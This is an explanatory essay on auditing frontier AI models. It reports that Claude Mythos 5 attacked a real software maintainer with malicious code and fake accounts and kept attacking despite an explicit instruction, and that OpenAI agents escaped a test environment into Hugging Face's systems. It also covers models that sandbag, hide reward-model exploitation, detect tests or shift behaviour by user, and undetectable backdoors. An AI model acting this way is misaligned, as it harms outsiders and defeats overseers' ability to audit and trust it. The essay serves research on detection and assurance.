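The user's identity can also affect a model's answers. In August 2026, the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks and changed only who the user appeared to be. The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The researchers presented each identity through an email address and a short note on the user's name and work.

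Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer and respond to a borderline harmful request. The average effects were small but too consistent to be chance. Compared with ordinary users, when the user was well known in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten.

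Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was named as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user was named as Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the model's confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

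Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can look there for signs that a model has recognised the user. This sometimes worked with older models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent. In the latest GPT and Claude models the figure is below 3 per cent, although their answers still change with the user. (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63 per cent.)

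Claude's confidence followed much the same pattern when it answered without written reasoning, so the effect does not depend on that reasoning. A model can therefore adapt to a user without leaving a trace that an auditor could read. These measurements do not show what caused the decline.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these changes. But testers usually invent their users, so audits may miss behaviour that appears only with real, prominent people. Auditors who log in under their own names may also see behaviour that ordinary customers do not.

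### The UK institute's investigation of Claude Mythos 5

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated persona. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

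*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the institute's inquiry. The researchers restarted the run from just before the attack, this time with a simulated internet. To the model's notes on its progress, they added up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so an auditor who had only questioned the model would have formed too favourable a view of it. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

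Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They searched the models' reasoning for statements that the tool results were fake.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Runs stating that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
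| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test may overstate the danger. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent figure hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, in which case the test understates the danger.

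The newer Claude models had lower attack rates than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the lower attack rates came from better training, from recognising the test, or from both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on the explanation. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which would normally put its rate below about 1 per cent. But the runs were not independent, because each exercise was run three times, and nobody knows how many of them the model took for tests.

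Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real. The July incident supports this, because the model said the same thing about a real person.

### What the published rates of awareness measure

Developers publish some figures on test awareness in system cards, the documents they issue with new models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports that the model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of cases when doing real work inside the company. Anthropic reported a much higher figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent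 of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy.

These two figures are not comparable, because one comes from real work and the other from tests. An auditor would want both rates for the same model, since a large gap between them would mean that the model can often tell tests from real tasks. A model that suspects a test in 29 per cent of tests and 29 per cent of real tasks cannot tell them apart.

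Even then, the figures cover only what a model writes down. While it worked, Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test of its conduct, but it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The rates also depend on the task. The institute found more mentions of testing in newer Claude models during long security exercises, while Transluce found fewer in newer models answering short questions. A low rate in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another. UK AISI had already warned in 2026 that its results on sabotage by AI models should be treated with caution because evaluation awareness was growing.

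### The auditing games for sandbagging

If a model gets a low score, an auditor usually cannot know whether it could have done better. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, avoided this problem by using models whose true abilities they knew. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on at least one test unless the input contained a password, which let the team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models were trained. Auditors in an earlier game had looked for a hidden objective in a model, and the harmless models in this one also tested whether auditors would raise false alarms.

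The blue team first worked for 160 hours without being able to train the models, and judged one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could train the models on up to sixteen correct answers per test. Its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent, but it still misjudged three of the five models, slightly worse than chance.

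| Method | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Looked through the answers for signs of holding back | Missed a sandbagger and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Prompting | Reworded requests to draw out better answers | Gave a correct warning about one sandbagger, but was unreliable overall |
| Deception probes | Used simple classifiers to read the model's internal activity | Correctly signalled one sandbagger on many tests, with false alarms elsewhere |
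| Training on the same test | Showed the model a single correct answer | Restored the full ability of every sandbagger, but also improved some harmless models |
| Other training | Used answers to different tests, or trained the model not to refuse | Did not reliably expose or remove sandbagging |
| Methods tried after the game | Added noise to internal activity, or split it into separate features | Showed some promise, but the researchers already knew the answers |

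Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method, probably because one example is too little to teach a difficult task. If a model's score jumps after one example, it probably had the ability already. But this inference is unreliable, because the harmless models also improved, and an example can also teach a model the answer format the test requires.

Taylor and colleagues therefore found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removing it is enough for some audits. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack can train it on a correct solution and test it again, without deciding whether the earlier low score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

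The evidence is still limited because there was only one blue team, both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Models with a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. But the red team trained its models specifically to avoid detection, so sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to find.

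### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an auditor can ever rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, and it can sell that service to applicants.

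Let h be a classifier from honest training and h′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that an auditor could finish in a feasible time,

P(the test flags h′) − P(the test flags h) ≈ 0

A test that flags 3 per cent of classifiers without a backdoor will also flag almost exactly 3 per cent of those with one. A clean result therefore provides almost no evidence that a classifier has no backdoor, and scores close to zero on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of evidential support.

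Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two settings. In one, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. A dishonest supplier can then put a backdoor into any classifier, and the auditor will not find even one input on which the altered version differs from the original. This proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature, the kind of code that authenticates software updates.

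In the other setting, the auditor has the complete model and its training data. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model: neural networks with a single hidden layer and models that use a method called random Fourier features. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve. Such assumptions are common in cryptography but unproven.

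The theorem does not show that any model in use has a backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable. Its result for auditors with full access does not cover large language models. Ordinary accuracy tests still work, because a classifier with an undetectable backdoor has to perform as well on normal inputs as one without a backdoor. The bank can therefore still measure how often its classifier misjudges ordinary applicants.

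The theorem undermines a certificate stating that an auditor examined a classifier from an untrusted supplier and found it free of backdoors. It also undermines certificates of robustness, because a classifier that can be fooled by a tiny change to any input may look the same as a robust one. Evidence for either claim has to come from the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or that the supplier could prove it had carried out the training correctly. Such proofs would require much more computing than the training alone, and they work best when the customer already knows which training procedure it wants. Customers can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to the inputs, but this does not give complete protection.

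A later result limits backdoors planted by data poisoning, a common method in which an attacker adds examples to the training data and the model learns from their labels when to misbehave. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that this training is itself a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

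Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender first needs representative examples of the trigger, which may come from red teaming or an incident investigation. The result does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, which do not depend on the labels.

### Sampling real use, examining internals and further training

Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants similar checks for AI. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. If a hospital checked 300 real summaries at random and found no leaks, it could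 put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the leak rate without having to correct for the model recognising tests.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions does not let auditors anticipate new problems. His objection is strongest for rare and severe harms, where even one failure in use is too many. A random sample would probably also miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody had used yet. Sampling is more useful as a check on the tests. If a model leaks data in 1 per cent of real cases but never did so in testing, the tests were unrepresentative.

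Someone also has to notice the harm in the sample. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model described its actions as acceptable in its reasoning.

Examining a model's internal activity might reveal that it recognizes a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention this. In the sandbagging game, the deception probes would have led to somewhat better predictions than the blue team made, but the team found the probes' signals hard to interpret and did not rely on them. The theorem also limits this approach, because for some models even a full inspection cannot reveal a backdoor.

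Further training has the best record against sandbagging, but the model needs correct answers to learn from. In the game, a stronger model supplied them. Human experts would have to write the answers for the most capable model in existence, and some dangerous tasks may have no expert solution to copy. The auditor also needs permission to train the model, and a hospital buying the record-summarising assistant would be unlikely to get it.

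## How an auditor's access limits the conclusion

An auditor who cannot train a model, inspect its internals or read its developer's records can still write an honest report, as long as the conclusion claims no more than the evidence supports. Accountants show how strong a conclusion is by giving either limited or reasonable assurance.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

For reasonable assurance, an accountant collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion in positive form. For limited assurance, the accountant collects less evidence and states the conclusion in negative form, according to ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*.

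Suppose the company behind the hospital's record-summarising assistant says it investigates every reported data leak within two days. An accountant giving limited assurance might interview the head of security, read the written procedure and report that nothing suggested the statement was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would also have to trace a sample of leak reports from arrival to investigation, and could then report that the statement was correct in all important respects. Even that conclusion could be mistaken. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the board that sets the international standards, calls reasonable assurance high but not absolute.

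The negative wording is easy to misread. A hospital manager in a hurry may take "we found nothing wrong" to mean "nothing is wrong".

### Kinds of access

The strength of an AI auditor's conclusion also depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Researchers distinguish several kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. The hospital has this simply by being a customer.
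- With gray-box access, the auditor can also see part of the model's inner workings, such as some of its activations, which are the intermediate results it computes for each input.
- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the full internals. These include all the activations and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.
- With what *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls outside-the-box access, the auditor can see how the company developed and runs the system, through its code, data, documents and internal test results.

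*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions, which rules out some of the strongest ways to examine it, such as interpreting its activations or training it further. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The second paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, but this is untrue of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

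### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for grading AI audits. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more, work for longer and take less on trust.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
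| Access to AI systems | Black-box access to several versions, plus written reasoning and output probabilities | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use | White-box access to all models, and the training data | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering |
| Access to the company | Written statements, organisation chart, a few interviews | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice |
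| Main methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, comparing practice with policy | Automatic monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on hardware, attacks on the verification system itself, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
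| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| What auditors cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to elicit, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampering in the hardware supply chain | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

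The example for AAL-1 is worded negatively, as in limited assurance, while the other three examples are worded positively. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit. They also describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

### From detecting errors to ruling out deception

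Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they also have to consider that the company may be lying to them, which changes what counts as good evidence.

Suppose a company has run 40 safety tests on a model and five had alarming results. An AAL-2 auditor who examines the records of ten tests chosen at random has a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the company deletes the five from the list before handing it over, that chance falls to zero, even if the auditor examines all 35 remaining tests. The auditor's conclusion therefore depends on the list being complete, which the auditor cannot confirm from the list itself.

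To detect such an omission, the auditor needs a second source to compare with the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. A company with 10,000 AI chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. If its declared work used 700,000, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 200,000. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model it did not mention. Compute accounting is technically difficult, so auditors at the lower levels will probably have to accept the company's own figures.

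Brundage and colleagues also propose comparing public documents with private ones, giving employees a protected way to report omissions, and drawing an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. Financial auditors already treat unjustified refusals this way.

An AAL-3 auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. When the stakes are very high, a reader who thinks the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat might therefore reject an AAL-3 conclusion and want AAL-4, which is meant for such readers. Brundage and colleagues took the idea of very high assurance from arms control and have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. AAL-4 would require hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what it is running.

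### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment on how access affects an audit. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams unaware of the objective to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned from artificial documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. Marks and colleagues then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An ordinary user might notice an odd film recommendation but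 would have no obvious way to connect it with the decimal places.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth could only query the model, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites that team's failure as evidence that access matters.

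This is suggestive but weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the black-box team. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered more.

Later experiments used AI auditors, which can repeat the game many times. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the game to an AI agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and interpreting its activations. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game while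 developing the agent, so it may find other hidden objectives less often.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model in December 2025 from Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. They also trained it not to confess, and simple black-box methods then failed almost completely. One such method gives the model the start of a text about an assistant's strange behaviour and lets it continue. In the original experiment, this had revealed information about the biases in 11.4 per cent of samples. The researchers found a pattern in the new model's activations that appeared whenever it exploited one of the biases. They did not run another game, so they could not say whether auditors would have recognised the pattern's significance.

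### When deeper access does not help

*AuditBench* gives the best evidence that more access does not always improve an audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
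|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped with some models, but on the hardest group of models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

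The agent often failed to use the useful evidence it had. In one case, the model was cheating on programming tests and a white-box tool pointed to the formats used in competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In other cases, the honesty tool made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Skilled human auditors might do better with the same tools. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the hidden behaviours were artificial.

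The human auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game also had deep access, but they misjudged most of the models. Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of two harmless ones.

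### Matching access to the question

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and measured how much three resources contributed to an audit: access to the model's internals, data (queries or transcripts), and the size of the auditor's own analysis program. The most useful resource depended on what the auditor was trying to find out.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger analysis program helped much more than access to internals, because the gap is calculated from the outputs. To find out whether the hospital's assistant omits more when summarizing women's records than men's, an auditor therefore needs many summaries and may have little use for the weights.

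In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Internal information raised its average score to roughly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goyal and colleagues explain that a developer can easily change one answer but would find it harder to fake all the internal calculations that lead to it.

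The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. On the same scale, an auditor with 3,000 example transcripts and no internal information scored 0.90. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's activations scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing to the score.

These scores were for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. On other kinds, the average score was only 0.67, even with all the data and full access, and for some kinds more access lowered the score. Real auditors seldom know beforehand how a model might deceive them, so 0.67 is probably the better guide.

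Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor could negotiate with a company, accepting less access in return for more queries or computing power. This seems sensible for measuring fairness. It would be a bad trade if the auditor suspects the company of substituting answers, because no number of queries made up for the missing access in that task. The exact figures may not apply to frontier models, since two of the three tasks used very small classifiers.

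### How a correct finding can mislead about a company

An auditor with full access to one model can still give readers a false impression of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one part of a company as enough to judge the whole. One form of this error, configuration drift, occurs when the company changes the system after the audit, but three others can arise even if nothing changes.

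An auditor may examine only the company's most visible product. AI developers also keep research versions, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public version of a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the company's engineers use a version without those refusals, connected to the company's own code. The auditor could not conclude from that finding what the internal version might do.

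Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together, as with the hospital's assistant once it could send email. A model may refuse a harmful request made in one conversation but help when a user splits the task across several conversations that each look innocent. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low. In either case, an auditor who tests only the model will misjudge the risk.

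A company may have strict identity checks, usage limits and abuse monitoring on its public service but protect its internal systems poorly, including the storage that holds the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

For these reasons, they want auditors to examine a company's models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making together. An auditor who cannot do this can still list what the audit left out and name the version examined, such as "version 3 of the public assistant", so that readers are less likely to mistake the conclusion for one about the whole company.

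### What access costs

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights could leak them or have them stolen. Internal documents can contain trade secrets, and training data can contain personal information that privacy law protects. Export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material, and an auditor who works for several rival companies may carry ideas between them. Even black-box access has risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use a model's answers to extract some of its training data or to train a competing model.

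Other industries have ways to limit such risks. When one company considers buying another, it often appoints a "clean team" that may read the target's secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work on the AI developer's premises or on devices it monitors, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its models to pass them.

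Hardware may help an auditor and a developer run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that does this inside a secure area of a chip, but by January 2026 they had tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Auditors also need time to use the access they are given. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing, because they cannot get anything done. At one minute per document, one person would need about eight working years to read them all. Chiodo wants auditors to have access mainly to people. An engineer can explain in ten minutes which of 50 test reports the company relied on when it released a model, and why it ignored the others.

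The results from *AuditBench* are consistent with Chiodo's argument, since the AI agent often did worse when it had more material to consider. But employees can be mistaken, loyal to their employer or afraid, so an auditor also needs documents to check what they say. Using interviews and documents together is particularly useful for finding gaps between policy and practice. For example, a release checklist may show that a safety team approved a model, and an interview may reveal that the team had one afternoon to decide.

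Auditors also need enough expertise to ask the right questions. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. Auditing a frontier developer this way would require a large and expensive team.

### The 2026 forecasts and what audits had reached

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated when auditors would be ready to work at each level.

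| Level | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Achievable already | None |
| AAL-2 | Early to mid-2026 | Investment in protecting companies' secrets and in standard methods |
| AAL-3 | Possibly early 2027 | Significant investment beginning soon |
| AAL-4 | Possibly late 2027 | Significant investment beginning soon |

The first forecast was unlikely to be wrong, because audits of this kind had already begun. Brundage and colleagues cite one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

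The forecast for AAL-2 looks too optimistic. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. In late November, Goyal and colleagues wrote that the conflict between auditors' need for access and companies' need for secrecy was unresolved. So neither condition for AAL-2 seems to have been met by December.

Even after one of the year's most serious incidents, outside access in practice fell far short of the proposal. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from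 their report. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, and even an AAL-1 auditor can query the system being audited.

The AALs are not an adopted standard. Brundage and colleagues propose them as an initial vocabulary for the field, and several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. Like the Orange Book's single grades, each AAL combines several things that can vary separately, such as the auditor's access and the length of the audit. An audit with white-box access for two weeks would not fit the table, nor would one with black-box access for two years.

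The levels also rate an audit by its inputs rather than by how often such audits reach the right answer. Researchers could measure that accuracy by hiding known problems in some test models, as in the auditing games, and counting how many problems the auditors find and how many harmless models they wrongly flag.

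## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

Even a thorough audit describes only one configuration of a system on particular dates, while customers use whatever the company is currently running. Changes to the configuration after the audit can make a correct conclusion false, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks.

Suppose an auditor tested version 3 of the hospital's record-summarising assistant in March. In June the product has the same name and version number, but the supplier could have changed any of these parts:

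| Part | A change the hospital might not notice | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request | A new line asks for shorter summaries | A summary omits a drug allergy |
| Filters | The supplier relaxes the letter filter after complaints about false alarms | A malicious letter reaches the model |
| Routing | Letters that look simple go to a cheaper model | Some summaries come from a model nobody audited |
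| Tools | The assistant gains access to email | It can send a record to a stranger |
| Memory | The assistant keeps notes between sessions | One patient's details appear in another's summary |
| Weights | The supplier stores each weight with less precision to save memory, which engineers call quantisation | The model makes errors that the audited version did not |

### How often services differ from what they advertise

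Some businesses resell access to many developers' models through a single gateway. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognise models by their answers and then tested ten gateways. On OpenAI's own service, the classifier attributed 97 per cent of GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 per cent. One gateway also seemed to lose context in long conversations. In the last two memory checks of a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o passed one of five attempts and then two of five through that gateway, but passed all five at both checks on OpenAI's service. The gateway may have switched models or silently dropped the earlier text.

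Unauthorised resellers may be worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers and tested three. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly on Google's service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These resellers are at the riskier end of the market, so a hospital that buys directly from a developer should expect fewer substitutions.

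### Statistical identity tests

A customer can look for a substitution by comparing the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Because a language model's answers vary, a single pair proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and the service, with the same settings, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both.
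2. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character. This count measures their similarity.
3. The auditor averages the similarity within each collection and between the two, and calculates a distance:

distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between them

4. The auditor pools the answers to each prompt, deals them at random into two new collections and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

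Suppose two trusted answers agree at 14 positions on average, two of the service's answers at 15, and a trusted answer and a service answer at 12. The distance is 14 + 15 − 2 × 12 = 5. If the pooled answers are randomly split into two groups 1,000 times and only three splits give a distance of 5 or more, the auditor can be fairly confident that the service is not running the same model in the same way.

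In simulations with 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests to a particular model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and all offered versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. One of Gao's colleagues on the study, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, which passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed this connection and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

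A failed test does not show the cause, which might be compression, a hidden watermark or a programming mistake. It also does not show that the answers are worse, since distance from the original was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems.

The test is also easy to evade. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a service sent a fifth of its requests to a compressed version. With smaller models, the test rarely detected compression even when every answer came from the compressed version. A dishonest supplier could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

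Newer tests are better at finding partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present one called IRIS, which asks a service for random numbers. Language models are poor at producing these, and each has its own habits. Suppose a service diverts a fraction ε of requests to a substitute that gives a telltale answer with probability q. The probability that m requests produce no telltale answer is

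(1 − ε × q)ᵐ

This has the same form as the rule of three, so the auditor needs about 3 / (ε × q) requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer. If the service diverts a tenth of its requests (ε = 0.1) and q is 0.6, the auditor needs about 50. The formula assumes that the genuine model almost never gives such an answer.

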